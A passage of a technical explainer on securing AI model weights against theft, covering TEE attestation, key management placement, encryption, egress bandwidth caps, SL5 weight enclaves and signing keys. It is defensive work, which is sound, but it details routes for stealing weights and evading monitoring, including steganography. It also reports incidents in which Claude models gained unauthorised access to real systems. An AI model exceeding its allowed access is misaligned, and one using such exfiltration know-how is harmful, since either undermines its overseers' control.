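| The certificates lead to the manufacturer, and the signature is valid | Write a false report on an ordinary computer |
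| The manufacturer has not revoked the certificates | Keep using a key that someone extracted from a genuine chip |
| The firmware is recent enough | Use a genuine TEE with a known flaw |
| The nonce is the one it just sent | Send an old report again |
| The measurements match an approved program | Run a program that copies out the weights, in a genuine TEE |
| Debugging is off | Read the approved program's memory with debugging tools |
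| The temporary public key is part of the signed report | Substitute another public key and receive a readable key |

If the processor and the accelerator each have a TEE, the KMS needs evidence about both. Otherwise an approved program could receive the key and then load the weights onto an accelerator that is not in confidential mode.

Even well-funded teams leave out necessary checks. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes a system in which the user's app, rather than a KMS, verifies the TEE before sending private messages. The auditors found 28 issues, eight of them serious. The TEE's attestation reports contained no nonce or timestamp, so an attacker who broke into one TEE once could have reused its report and connection keys indefinitely. The app also relied on the version number reported by the firmware, which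 old, compromised firmware can falsify. The version in AMD's signed certificate is reliable because the firmware cannot forge it.

A third flaw was that the TEE loaded some settings only after the hardware had measured the software. An insider could have used one of these settings to load malicious code, and the report would still have looked correct. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, fixed these flaws before launch. A KMS with the same flaws would release the key to an attacker's program.

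AWS KMS uses a simpler exchange with Nitro Enclaves, AWS's TEEs, which are locked-down virtual machines that AWS's hypervisor isolates from the rest of the server. Trail of Bits found that the KMS ignores the nonce field and accepts any report up to five minutes old. It also does not tie the report to the rest of the request. During those five minutes, a malicious host can attach a report it has observed to a different request. The host can't read the reply, which only the TEE can open, but it can collect replies and use them to confuse the program in the TEE.

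An attacker who can also change the traffic is more dangerous, because they can make a TEE encrypt weights with a key they know. When the TEE asks the KMS for a new key to encrypt freshly trained weights, the attacker can invent one, encrypt it with the TEE's public key and return it as the KMS's answer. Trail of Bits advises starting the encrypted connection inside the TEE and building Amazon's certificate into the measured program, so that the host cannot impersonate the KMS.

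### Envelope encryption

Sending 1 TB of weights through a KMS would be slow and would expose them to the KMS. Envelope encryption avoids both problems by encrypting the weights with a data key, then encrypting the data key with a second key that stays in the KMS. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the second key the key encryption key; a shorter name is "wrapping key".

To prepare the model, the owner asks the KMS for a data key and receives a readable copy and a wrapped copy. The owner encrypts the weights with the readable copy, deletes that copy, and stores the wrapped one next to the encrypted file. To load the model, the TEE sends the wrapped key to the KMS, which unwraps it, encrypts it with the TEE's temporary public key so that only the TEE can open it, and sends it back. AWS explains that its KMS returns the key in this form when the request includes an attestation report, and in readable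 form otherwise.

Weights can be packaged in different ways. *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025), from the software company Red Hat, describes weights that travel as an encrypted container image, the standard package for cloud programs. The TEE gets the key for the image only after attestation.

One wrapping key can protect many models, and the KMS handles only a few bytes per model. But the data key has to leave the KMS, and anyone who obtains it once can decrypt every copy of that encrypted file, now or later. Replacing the wrapping key doesn't change this. Trail of Bits points out that data keys remain readable after the owner replaces a compromised wrapping key in AWS KMS. Instead, the owner has to encrypt the whole terabyte again with a new data key and delete the old encrypted copies.

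### Why the example file needs at least 15 pieces

AES-GCM is a common encryption method that also detects changes to the data. The US standards institute NIST limits one AES-GCM message to 2^39 − 256 bits in its Special Publication 800-38D. This equals 2^36 − 32 bytes, a figure that also appears in RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2017), a list of corrections to internet standards. The limit is about 68.7 gigabytes, or just under 64 GiB (gibibytes, units of 2^30 bytes).

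The limit comes from the 32-bit counter that AES-GCM uses to number a message's 16-byte blocks. The counter has 2^32 possible values, enough for exactly 64 GiB, and NIST's limit is two blocks lower. In a longer message the counter would repeat, and AES-GCM would mask two different parts of the file with the same sequence of bits. Someone who compared the two encrypted parts could then learn about the weights.

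The example file is one terabyte (10^12 bytes), which is 14.55 times this limit, so it needs at least 15 separately encrypted pieces. A one-tebibyte file (2^40 bytes) would need 17, because 16 pieces would hold 512 bytes too few.

Each piece needs its own initialisation vector, a value that must never repeat under the same key. NIST warns that a repetition can destroy the protection almost entirely. With 15 pieces, the owner can use each piece's number as its vector. Engineers often prefer random vectors and much smaller pieces, which a program can load and check one by one. For random vectors, NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2025) gives a limit of 2^32 encryptions per key. With pieces of 4,096 bytes, one copy of the example file uses about 244 million encryptions, so the key reaches its limit after 17 copies. Using a new data key for each copy avoids this.

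The owner also has to stop the host from swapping one piece for another. AES-GCM can authenticate extra information without encrypting it, such as the model's name, its version and the piece's number. If the host then replaces a piece with one from an older version, the check fails. AWS KMS has a similar feature for wrapped data keys, called the encryption context, but Trail of Bits warns that it works only if the TEE chooses the context itself.

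The right to encrypt needs protection for the same reason. An attacker with this right can create a file and a wrapped key that the TEE accepts as genuine. If the program that reads the file has a bug, a specially built file could give the attacker control inside the TEE, where the real weights may also be. Trail of Bits recommend withdrawing encryption rights from everyone outside the TEE after the initial set-up.

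### Three places for the KMS

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for the KMS. The table adds what happens in an outage.

| | The cloud provider's KMS | A KMS on the owner's machine | A KMS inside the TEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can decrypt, apart from the approved program | Anyone who can edit the policy, and the provider | Anyone who controls that machine or can forge a report | Anyone who can break the TEE or get a harmful program approved |
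| What the owner must build | A correct policy | The KMS, its key storage, the report checks and a secure connection | The KMS, and a way to keep the key through restarts and updates |
| In an outage | No new server can load the model until the provider restores the service | No new server can load the model until the owner restores the machine or the connection | If every TEE that holds the key stops, the key may be lost for good |

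In all three cases, a running model can continue if the KMS fails, because its weights are already in the accelerators' memory. The failure becomes a problem when a server restarts or the owner needs more servers.

The provider's KMS is the easiest to use, because it may already support conditions on attestation reports. But the provider has physical and network access to it and could bypass the key's release policy. The owner can forbid all future changes to the policy, which blocks attacks that rely on editing it. However, this makes updates and bug fixes difficult, and AWS's support staff can still restore the default policy if a key's owner asks them to. Trail of Bits do not know how AWS verifies such a request, and doubt that anyone at AWS would check whether a TEE depends on the key.

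Running the KMS on the owner's machine keeps the key from the cloud provider and prevents an attacker who has only a cloud account from editing the policy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that this eliminates the risk of policy edits by an attacker, but an attacker who takes over the account of the owner's administrator can still change the rules. The owner also has to write the report checks, and the WhatsApp audit found many mistakes in checks of this kind.

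The provider can remain a risk if it signs the attestation reports. Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024) stresses that AWS owns both the servers and the key that signs the enclaves' reports, so users have to trust AWS completely. A malicious AWS could forge a report and use it to obtain the weights' key, even from a KMS in the owner's office. With Intel's SGX, an older kind of TEE, the cloud provider controls the server but Intel controls the signing key. An owner who moves the KMS out of the provider's reach should also check who signs the reports.

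A KMS inside the TEE generates the key there and never lets it out. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's requirements for SL4 and SL5 as effectively making this option mandatory. It is also the hardest to build. Some TEEs have no permanent storage of their own, so the key exists only in memory and is lost unless at least one TEE holding it keeps running. The owner can reduce this risk by copying the key to other TEEs after checking their reports.

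Updates also complicate this option, because a new version of the program has different measurements and the old version needs a rule for which successor may receive the key. If the owner can approve any successor, they could approve a harmful one. This option therefore shifts trust from the people who edit the KMS policy to the people who approve programs. The section after next covers that approval.

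### What an HSM adds

A hardware security module (HSM) behind the KMS prevents anyone from copying the wrapping key. An attacker who breaks into the KMS software can still ask the HSM to unwrap data keys, but only until the owner locks the attacker out. Without an HSM, a single break-in could expose the wrapping key and, with it, every model whose data key it protects.

The HSM does not stop the policy-edit attack, because it decrypts for any caller that the policy accepts. Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that a KMS changes the condition for decrypting from "knowing the key" to having authorisation. The attacker needs only one authorised request, because the data key leaves the HSM by design.

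A caller with a genuine attestation report may still be the wrong one to receive the key. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* gives an example from the company's own system, which treats a whole server as one TEE. The hardware measures the server's software when the server starts, before anyone knows which programs will run on it. Two programs on the server therefore have the same measurements, and a policy that checks only these would let either program fetch the other's key. The company now ties each key release to a specific program and its start-up settings.

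AWS probably also performs some sensitive steps outside the HSM. Trail of Bits thinks the encrypted connection most likely ends on an ordinary AWS server, which probably also encrypts the data key for the TEE. If so, an AWS insider could theoretically interfere with the exchange. This is an informed guess from outside AWS, but an owner who has to defend against the provider's staff can't safely assume that the HSM protects the whole exchange.

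### Debugging and retired images

Developers need to look inside a TEE while they are building it, so TEEs often have a debug mode. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if a TEE in debug mode can obtain the key, someone can probably decrypt the weights outside a TEE as well.

According to AWS, all measurements in the reports of enclaves in debug mode are zero. A policy that requires the measurements of an approved program therefore rejects these enclaves. The risk is that a developer adds the zero values to the policy for a test and forgets to remove them. Because the zeros are the same for every program, the policy then accepts any enclave in debug mode whose caller has the other necessary permissions.

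*Enclave Operations*, the manual for Containment Chamber, an open-source project that uses Nitro Enclaves, describes a start-up script that blocks debug mode in production. The script prevents someone from enabling debug mode by accident, but an attacker who controls the host could change the script or its settings. The KMS must therefore also refuse to release the key to an enclave in debug mode.

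Old versions of the approved program are harder to deal with. Suppose version 1 has a bug that lets an attacker run code inside the TEE. The owner replaces it everywhere with version 2, but the KMS policy still accepts version 1. An attacker who controls a host can start the old image, obtain a genuine report, receive the key and then exploit the bug. Every signature and measurement is correct, and the only mistake is the outdated policy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this attack "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave".

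The remedy is to remove the old version's measurement after each update. Containment Chamber's instructions are to add the new measurement, update all servers, and then remove the old one. In an emergency, the owner may have to remove the old measurement first and accept an interruption.

AWS offers two ways to identify a program in the policy, and each has a drawback. PCR0 is the measurement of one specific image, so the owner has to edit the policy at every update, and someone needs the right to do so. PCR8 identifies the certificate that signed the image. A policy based on PCR8 stays the same from version to version, so far fewer people need the right to edit it. But it accepts every old image signed with the same certificate, including vulnerable ones. According to Containment Chamber's manual, the certificate should need replacing only every few years. An owner who uses PCR8 should therefore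 be ready to change the certificate as soon as a serious bug appears, or combine PCR8 with a version check.

### Requiring more than one person

The policy-edit attack works because one account can carry out every step. An owner can require a second person to approve any policy change, or divide the rights so that no one person has enough to complete the attack.

Anthropic published details of its rule for access to weights in May 2025, in a report on ASL-3, a set of protections for its more capable models. Any employee who needs access has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. In the accompanying announcement, Anthropic says other security-conscious organisations had already established this practice, and counts it among more than 100 controls.

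The rule makes it harder for an outsider to steal weights through one hijacked account, and it limits how long a forgotten permission remains useful. It protects less against a skilled insider who can invent a convincing reason, or against two people who work together. Anthropic's standard put "sophisticated" insiders out of scope. It defined them as people who have lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access, which includes the people who use the approval process.

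The evidence that the rule works comes mainly from Anthropic. The company reports outside audits of its security design and simulated attacks by outside testers, but gives no results for this control. It also listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" to its controls as work still to do, which matters because an attacker will look for those exceptions. Anthropic requires companies that host its models to have equivalent protections, including approval of access for model deployments and logs of who did what.

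Requiring a second person to approve access to the weights is not enough if one person can still edit the key policy. The second person also has to approve any change to the policy, any return to an old policy and any new administrator, since each can lead to decryption.

Cryptography can enforce a similar rule. Containment Chamber's *AWS Setup for Enclave* recommends splitting the program's master key with Shamir's secret sharing, which requires a chosen number of shares (the threshold) to rebuild the key. Each share is protected by its own KMS key, in a separate AWS account run by a different person or team. With three shares and a threshold of two, an attacker has to take over two accounts, and the TEE can still rebuild the key if one account fails. Raising the threshold to three forces the attacker to take over all three accounts, but the TEE then can't load the model if any account fails.

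Each account's administrators should review a new program version independently before they add it to their policy. If they approve whatever the first team approved, the split protects against hijacked accounts but not against a harmful program. The split also does not protect against AWS itself if all the accounts are with AWS.

### Keeping the KMS offline, and logging

For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the KMS offline by default, so that it cannot release a key, and connecting it only when a server has to decrypt the weights. This suits a large model that an owner loads once and runs for days. If ten servers load the example model on Monday morning, the KMS may need to be online for only a few minutes that week.

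Keeping the KMS offline works much less well for a service that constantly starts and stops servers. If a server crashes at night, it has to wait until someone connects the KMS. Connecting it automatically avoids the wait, but an attacker who controls a host could then crash the server on purpose to bring the KMS online. The attacker would still have to pass the report checks, so keeping the KMS offline gives attackers fewer opportunities but does not replace the other protections.

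Logging helps the owner notice an attack. AWS says its logging service, CloudTrail, records requests that include attestation reports. The owner knows roughly how many servers started on a given day and can compare this with the number of decryptions. A decryption without a matching start is suspicious, and so is a policy that changes twice within an hour. The logs should be stored where KMS administrators cannot alter them, or an attacker with an administrator's account can delete the evidence.

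But a log does not prevent the first theft. By the time an alarm goes off, the attacker may already have the data key. The owner can then only stop the download of the encrypted terabyte, if it hasn't finished. An alarm on policy changes is more valuable because it can go off before the first illegitimate decryption. Outsiders have fewer ways to verify an owner's promises. Trail of Bits knows of no public, tamper-evident log of KMS policies that a user of the service could check.

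### Limits on the provider's operators

A cloud provider's employees may have more power over a server than the customer's administrators, but providers can restrict this power. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, AWS designed its Nitro System, the hardware and hypervisor under its virtual servers, so that its operators have no access to customers' data. AWS also promises this in its service terms.

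Outsiders can hardly verify such a promise themselves. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a review of AWS's claims by the security company NCC Group as third-party verification. The review is better evidence than AWS's word alone, but it dates from 2023, and AWS can change its software and procedures at any time. A contract lets the owner claim damages after a breach but doesn't recover the weights.

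Even if a cloud provider restricts access to customers' data, an operator who cannot read a server's memory might still be able to change the policy that decides who gets the key. Providers typically have an administrative side, through which operators can shut services down, copy them or change their settings, including their security policies. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that providers restrict this side too.

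AWS's design and its review are probably reassuring enough for an owner who fears outside criminals. But an owner who fears a state that could compel or infiltrate the provider should not let the same company run the servers, hold the key and sign the attestation reports.

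## What can network components stop?

An attacker who has obtained the decryption key, or broken into a machine where the weights are unencrypted, still has to get the weights out of the data centre. A device on the only network route out can make this very slow by capping how much data leaves per second. The cap holds even if the attacker controls every server behind the device and can switch off their logs, read their memory and run any program on them.

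The cap fails if the attacker also controls the device or finds another way out. The device's administrators therefore need separate accounts, and nobody should be able to change its settings from the servers it limits. Other exits are easy to overlook. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models had reached the internet through a misconfiguration in another company's test environment. The incidents did not involve weights, but a cap on a network's planned exits would not limit data leaving through an unplanned one.

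Automated tests can find some of these exits. In its 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gives the example of a test that checks whether new infrastructure code has connected two machines that should not be able to exchange traffic. Such a test covers only the connections that someone thought to list.

### How long 1 TB takes to leave

The 1 TB example file has 8 trillion bits. Dividing this by the cap gives the shortest time a thief would need to move the file over the network. The table also gives the time if the thief can use ten exits, each with its own cap, or needs a smaller file.

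| Cap per exit | 1 TB, one exit | 1 TB, ten exits | 500 GB, one exit | 70 GB, one exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes | 1.1 hours | 9 minutes |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 9.3 days | 46 days | 6.5 days |
| 100 kbit/s | 2.5 years | 93 days | 1.3 years | 65 days |

A thief can shrink a 1 TB model to 500 GB by rounding each parameter from 8 bits to 4, which makes the model somewhat worse. This requires access to the unencrypted weights, because encrypted data looks random and hardly compresses. An owner should therefore base calculations on the smallest copy still worth stealing, which may be much smaller than the file in storage.

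A thief can send a different part of the file through each network exit, or from each data centre that holds a copy. If the thief shrinks the file to half its size and uses ten exits, the theft takes less than five days instead of 93. The owner therefore needs a limit on the total data sent through all exits, which is harder to enforce because each device can measure only its own traffic.

A limit on outgoing bandwidth protects smaller models much less. At 1 Mbit/s, an attacker could copy out a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte per parameter, in under a week. If the secret is only a 200-megabyte set of changes to a published model, copying it out would take 27 minutes.

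A cap on outgoing data can't stop a 32-byte key from leaking, so an owner who relies on a cap should also keep the encrypted copies of the weights behind it, instead of in ordinary cloud storage.

In RAND's classification, OC3 operations last several months and OC4 operations last a year, so either kind of attacker could wait the 93 days needed to steal the 1 TB file at 1 Mbit/s. At 100 kbit/s, the theft would take 2.5 years, which is longer than an OC4 operation but not necessarily longer than an OC5 one. The attacker would have to stay unnoticed the whole time, and the model might no longer be worth much by the end.

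### How low can the cap go?

A limit on outgoing network traffic must still let the model's answers through. In a test by Yin and Wang, one B300 GPU running a 27-billion-parameter model produced about 4,100 tokens per second, which is about 130 kbit/s at roughly four bytes of text per token. A cap of 100 kbit/s would slow down this GPU, while a cap of 1 Mbit/s would be enough for about seven of them.

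Suppose a popular service produces a million tokens per second. The text alone needs 32 Mbit/s, and at that speed the example file could leave in less than three days. A thief who used the full capacity would displace the users' answers, and people would complain. A thief who used only 1% of it, or 320 kbit/s, would finish in about 290 days.

The owner can make this harder by comparing the traffic with the service's own records. If the answers account for 32 Mbit/s but the device forwards 40, the other 8 need an explanation. This comparison doesn't reveal a thief who hides the weights inside normal-looking answers (steganography). Thiergart and colleagues recommend monitoring for that too, but rely on the cap for protection if monitoring fails.

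They also suggest ways to send less data out. The owner can remove the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves, or combine many results into one. Systems that need a lot of data from the model can move inside the protected area. A model that does research could send out only the plan for an experiment, for less capable models outside to run.

All this assumes that the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave. Thiergart and colleagues write that an owner needs other controls if they aren't. They leave the right cap as an open question that depends on the model's size and the attacker.

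For theft of the example model to take at least a year, even if the thief halves the file's size, the owner can allow a total of about 127 kbit/s across all exits. That is roughly the text output of the one B300 above. A cap this low may be workable for a model that does internal research and returns short results. A public service with many users needs a much higher cap, which mainly gives the owner a few days to notice the theft.

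### A cap in hardware or in software

A cap set in software costs little and is easy to change. An administrator enters a rule in a router, a firewall or the cloud provider's network settings, and can set different limits for different destinations or raise a limit for an unusually large transfer. But an attacker who takes over the administrator's account can also raise the limit. If they change it from 1 Mbit/s to 1 Gbit/s, they can copy out a terabyte of weights overnight.

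A cap fixed in hardware doesn't have this weakness. The simplest version is a connection that physically cannot transmit data faster than the cap. To raise the limit, someone has to go to the exit and replace a part, so a stolen password is not enough. Thiergart and colleagues require hardware-enforced caps because they limit a theft even if nobody detects it.

This is less convenient for the owner, because engineers have to change equipment in a high-security building if the cap turns out to be too low. The owner also has to trust the device's manufacturer and everyone with access to it. A device marketed as a hardware limiter may still run firmware with adjustable settings, in which case the owner should find out who can change them and from where.

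Whichever version the owner chooses, the cap needs testing. The NIST control on which Thiergart and colleagues base this requirement includes regular exfiltration tests, in which testers try to get data out. To test a cap, they could send a large dummy file through every known exit and measure how long each transfer takes.

### Weight enclaves in the SL5 draft

Thiergart and colleagues put the systems for developing, training and internally using the most sensitive models on a separate "SL5 network". It is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. It contains weight enclaves, which are smaller networks for the systems that need direct access to the weights, including those for training, fine-tuning, answering requests and studying the model's inner workings.

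Because only tested and signed programs may run in an enclave, engineers can't write and try out code there interactively. Most research takes place outside the enclaves, in the larger SL5 network. Experiments that AI models write and run themselves also belong in that network, in confined environments with few privileges.

Hardware at the edge of each enclave caps the rate of outgoing traffic. An attacker who takes over a researcher's computer on the SL5 network can send requests to the model, but data comes back only at the capped speed. The attacker must then get the data out of the SL5 network, which has no outside connection.

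The draft also covers exits that a network device cannot monitor. The buildings need shielding against radio signals and filtered power lines, and all equipment has to be wired. People enter and leave through a small room with two interlocking doors. Any cable that carries an enclave's traffic outside the secured area needs a hardened or alarmed conduit, even if the traffic is encrypted.

The SL5 network has no publicly accessible parts, so customers cannot use a model on it. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind an AI company that is close to automating its own research and uses its best model internally. If the company also sells access to that model, it needs another copy of the weights outside the SL5 network, which a thief would presumably target.

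### Two encryptors in series

The SL5 network can span several sites, such as a data centre and an office in another city. Traffic between them crosses cables that the company does not fully control, where a state might intercept it. Thiergart and colleagues require at least two network encryptors at each end of such a connection, one after the other and from different manufacturers. Each must meet at least Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for cryptographic devices.

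The data passes through them as follows:

1. The inner encryptor, next to the protected network, encrypts the data.
2. The outer encryptor encrypts the result again and sends it to the other site.
3. The two encryptors there remove the layers in reverse order.

Encrypting data with an inner and then an outer encryptor protects against a flaw in one manufacturer's firmware, hardware or key management, provided that the two products don't share the faulty component. An attacker who uses a backdoor in the outer encryptor finds only data that the inner one has already encrypted, and if the inner one leaves the data readable, the outer one still encrypts it before it leaves the building. This arrangement follows the "Rule of Two" of the US National Security Agency (NSA).

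The encryptors protect against eavesdroppers on the cable. They do not stop a thief inside the network, because they encrypt and transmit stolen weights like any other data. They can also make the connection less reliable. An encryptor that blocks all traffic when it fails is safer than one that lets unencrypted data through, but with two in series, a failure in either one can interrupt the connection. The draft also leaves open how to provide backups for them.

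Thiergart and colleagues are not sure that FIPS 140-3 Level 3 is enough against the strongest states. The US government and its contractors can use encryptors that meet a higher standard, NSA Type 1. These may be preferable if the government is willing to help.

### What this means for training at several sites

Each weight enclave must be in a single facility. A company can have enclaves at several sites but may not connect them directly by network. Any transfer over the cap must travel under guard on encrypted physical media, such as drives.

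Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether even several encryptors in series can secure a fast long-distance connection against a state. If the encryptors can't, an eavesdropper on a fast link between two enclaves would get the weights at the link's full speed, however low the caps are at the other exits.

This rule could make it impossible to train one model at several sites. If two sites trained the example model together, they would regularly have to combine the gradients (proposed corrections to the weights) that each site calculates. At one byte per parameter, a full set of gradients is as large as the weights, so sending it at 1 Mbit/s would also take 93 days.

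Ordinary training combines the gradients after every step, which is too often to carry them between sites on drives in a van. Thiergart and colleagues mention a speculative alternative in which the sites use reinforcement learning, where a model learns from feedback on its own attempts, and exchange gradients on physical media once a day. A three-month training run would then have about 90 exchanges. They don't claim this would produce an equally good model, and they ask for other ideas.

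A company can avoid the problem by training at one site, but then it needs all the accelerators and their electricity there. For a company with computing capacity already spread across several regions, the ban could be one of the most expensive requirements in the draft. Building around it would be premature until someone has settled whether encrypted long-distance links are safe enough.

### What Anthropic has said about its limits

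Anthropic has used egress limits since at least May 2025. In its ASL-3 report, Anthropic described them as preliminary and more experimental than its other main measures. To introduce them, Anthropic had to find out what data was leaving its internal systems, which had the immediate benefit of helping it detect and respond to attacks.

In the announcement that accompanied the report, Anthropic said that its security systems can block traffic when bandwidth use is unusual. It expected its bandwidth limits to become low enough over time that a thief would find it very difficult to remove the weights unnoticed. It also thought it might eventually have to move the weights to air-gapped networks, and saw the limits as preparation for that.

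In February 2026, Anthropic wrote in a report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 that the limits make the theft of "multi-terabyte model weights more time-consuming and detectable". The later report on Mythos Preview uses the same words. This claim is more modest than the goal from 2025. In these descriptions, Anthropic doesn't give a figure for the cap or say whether hardware or software enforces it. A 3 TB model would take under 7 hours to transfer out at 1 Gbit/s and more than 7 years at 100 kbit/s, so without that figure readers can't tell whether theft would take hours or years.

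The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), which summarises the company's next account of its security, still lists egress limits among ten controls. Anthropic removed its caveats about six of the ten from the public version without identifying which six, so readers cannot tell whether the egress limits have known gaps. According to the same post, Anthropic expects theft to become harder to prevent as it adds computing capacity at providers with uneven security. Each new provider can add network exits that Anthropic has to find and cap.

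The Mythos Preview report lists other network measures. Anthropic rejects sensitive operations from outside approved network locations, so a thief with a stolen login cannot perform them from their own computer. An attacker who already controls a machine in an approved location still passes this check. Anthropic also separates networks of different sensitivity and blocks the copying of weights to cloud storage outside its security perimeter.

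Senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft, but Thiergart and colleagues say that contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it. The staff's involvement is not evidence that either company uses hardware caps or weight enclaves. Anthropic says it designed its current protections mainly against non-state attackers.

### Links between accelerators

A low cap cannot work inside a group of accelerators that run one model together, because they have to exchange data constantly and very fast. Yin and Wang measured 510 gigabytes per second between two B300s in confidential mode, which is enough to transfer one terabyte in about two seconds.

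Encryption has to protect these links instead, so that someone who attaches a probe or controls a switch along the way sees only encrypted data.

The accelerators also have to verify each other's identity. If the host arranged the connection, it could connect them to an accelerator under the attacker's control, and they would send it data it could decrypt. In the SL5 draft, the accelerators therefore check each other's identity with keys in their hardware, without relying on the host.

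The older Hopper GPUs can instead use a mode called Protected PCIe, in which the operator gives a whole group of connected GPUs to one customer and treats the links between them as private. This keeps other customers out, but it is secure only if nobody taps the links. It also wastes capacity if the customer needs only two of the GPUs.

NVIDIA's encrypted links connect at most eight GPUs, so a model that needs ten accelerators also has to send data over another network between servers. Yin and Wang did not study that network. The owner needs to encrypt it separately, and should check that the encryption covers traffic between accelerators as well as traffic between ordinary programs.

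### Network cards that enforce rules

Some network cards, often called SmartNICs or data processing units (DPUs), have their own processor, memory and operating system. The server's traffic passes through the card, which can filter, encrypt or slow it down. If only a separate team can configure the card, an intruder with full control of the server's operating system cannot remove the card's rules.

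Unlike a device at the edge of the data centre, a network card can let a server exchange data at full speed with the other machines that run the model and block all other traffic. This makes it harder for an attacker who breaks into one server to reach the next.

Cards limit theft less effectively than a single cap at the edge, because each card is a separate exit. A hundred servers, each allowed to send 100 kbit/s, can together send 10 Mbit/s, enough to move the example file in about nine days. An owner who uses such cards should also keep the cap at the edge.

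The separation from the host also depends on how the operator sets up the card. Some cards let the host change their settings unless the operator turns this off. A second, ordinary network card in the same server lets traffic bypass the first card's rules. The card's software also adds another manufacturer's code and updates to the trusted computing base.

### What a Blackwell customer cannot verify

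On a B300 server, the eight GPUs exchange data through two switches. Several customers can share the server, each with a confidential virtual machine and a group of one, two, four or eight GPUs. NVIDIA's Fabric Manager, a program on the host, helps set up the switches before a customer's virtual machine starts. The routing tables in the switches then determine where data can go between GPUs.

Yin and Wang ran two customers' virtual machines at the same time, each with two GPUs. Each machine could detect only its own GPUs, and neither could detect the network cards through which the host manages the switches. This result is encouraging, but the server was correctly configured and no malicious host tried to break the separation.

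A customer can check the processor's TEE and the GPUs, and can see which GPUs are connected and whether the links appear healthy. But they cannot verify which version of the Fabric Manager is running, how the operator configured it, or what is in the routing tables. No attestation report covers these, so the customer has to trust the operator about them.

If the encryption between GPUs works as NVIDIA intends, a host that misroutes the data should not be able to read it. The host might still interrupt the connection or learn something from the amount and timing of the traffic. When the host controls the routes, the data's secrecy therefore depends on the encryption alone, and Yin and Wang did not test whether the encryption withstands such a host.

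Yin and Wang found that, even without an attacker, the Fabric Manager sometimes kept outdated information about the groups, which caused errors in customers' virtual machines. A related bug prevented them from testing calculations on a group of eight GPUs. They recommend checking the state of the switches before each start. The operator runs this check, so it helps against faults but not against a dishonest operator.

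To close the gap, Yin and Wang propose signing the routing tables and moving the Fabric Manager into a virtual machine that can produce its own attestation report. A customer could then verify both before loading any weights. Until then, a customer who rents all eight GPUs doesn't share the switches with other customers, but the host still controls the switches. Using a single GPU avoids the switches, but a B300 has less than 300 gigabytes of memory and the example model needs at least four B300s.

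## Who signs what, and where should the signing keys be?

Signing the routing tables, as Yin and Wang propose, would let a customer notice if the host had changed them. To sign a file, a program computes the file's hash, which is typically only 32 bytes long even for the 1 TB example file, and combines it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the private key can produce it.

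A valid signature shows where a file came from and that nobody has changed it since it was signed, but it does not hide the contents. A thief can read signed weights as easily as unsigned ones, delete the signature and run the model, so the owner still needs encryption to keep the weights secret.

Encrypted weights still need a signature. AES-GCM detects changes, but anyone with the data key can produce a new file that passes the check. With a signature, a hundred machines can verify the weights without being able to forge a new version. If the program in the TEE checks the signature before it reads the weights, an attacker who has only permission to encrypt can't get it to read a specially built file.

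Publishing the signature of secret weights can help a thief a little, because a buyer can use it to confirm that the stolen copy is genuine. The owner can avoid this by encrypting the signature along with the weights.

### Five kinds of signature

| What the signature covers | Who signs, and where | Who verifies, and where | What a thief of the signing key can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip firmware | The chip's manufacturer, at its own site | The chip, at every start | Write firmware that turns off the chip's other protections |
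| Code that handles weights | The model's owner, or several parties, in a build service or an HSM | The KMS before it releases the key, the host, or the accelerator | Approve a program that copies out the weights |
| The weights file | The owner, after training | The program that loads the weights, or a person who downloads them | Pass off an altered model as the owner's, but not read the real weights |
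| Attestation reports | The chip, with a key that should never leave it | The KMS or a user's software | Imitate a protected machine and ask for the decryption key |
| Permissions to use a model | The owner's service for identities or licences, usually in the cloud | A gateway, the KMS or the program in the TEE | Issue themselves a permission |

The firmware key is the most dangerous to lose. Thiergart and colleagues point out that firmware implements all the other security mechanisms, so an attacker who can change it can disable memory isolation, attestation and encrypted data paths. A stolen firmware key may work on every chip of the same type, whoever owns it. The thief still has to install the malicious firmware on the victim's machine, and a verifier that compares measurements may detect an unknown version.

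The key that signs a company's own code is a more convenient target for a thief who wants only that company's weights. What the thief can do with the key depends on the KMS policy. If the policy specifies a certificate (PCR8 on AWS), the stolen key is enough to get a program approved. If it specifies particular images (PCR0), the thief also needs someone to add the new program's measurement to the policy.

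An attacker who steals the key that signs the weights file can use it for sabotage, such as replacing the model with one that has a hidden backdoor. Stolen attestation keys, which the next section covers, lead more directly to theft of the weights.

Signed permissions are the least developed of the five. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a manifest from the company OPAQUE that ties weights to approved hardware. The manifest's public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of reports from real chips, so it shows little about how the scheme would hold up against an attacker.

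### Where to keep a signing key

An owner can keep the key that signs code in several places. The table assumes an attacker has broken into the build server, the machine that turns source code into a finished program.

| Where the key is | What the attacker can do | What this suits |
|---|---|---|
| On the build server | Copy the key and sign programs anywhere, until verifiers reject it | Test versions that never receive real weights |
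| In a cloud KMS | Request signatures while they have access, but not copy the key | Programs that change every day |
| In an offline HSM | Submit a malicious program and hope that someone signs it | Programs that change a few times a year |
| In shares held by several parties | The same, but enough of the parties have to agree | Programs that handle the most valuable weights |

How often a key has to sign limits where it can be kept. A chip produces attestation reports at any hour without a person present, so its key has to be inside the chip. A service that issues ten-minute permissions can't wait for an employee to unlock a safe. But the program that loads the weights may change only every few months, so keeping its signing key in an offline HSM causes little inconvenience.

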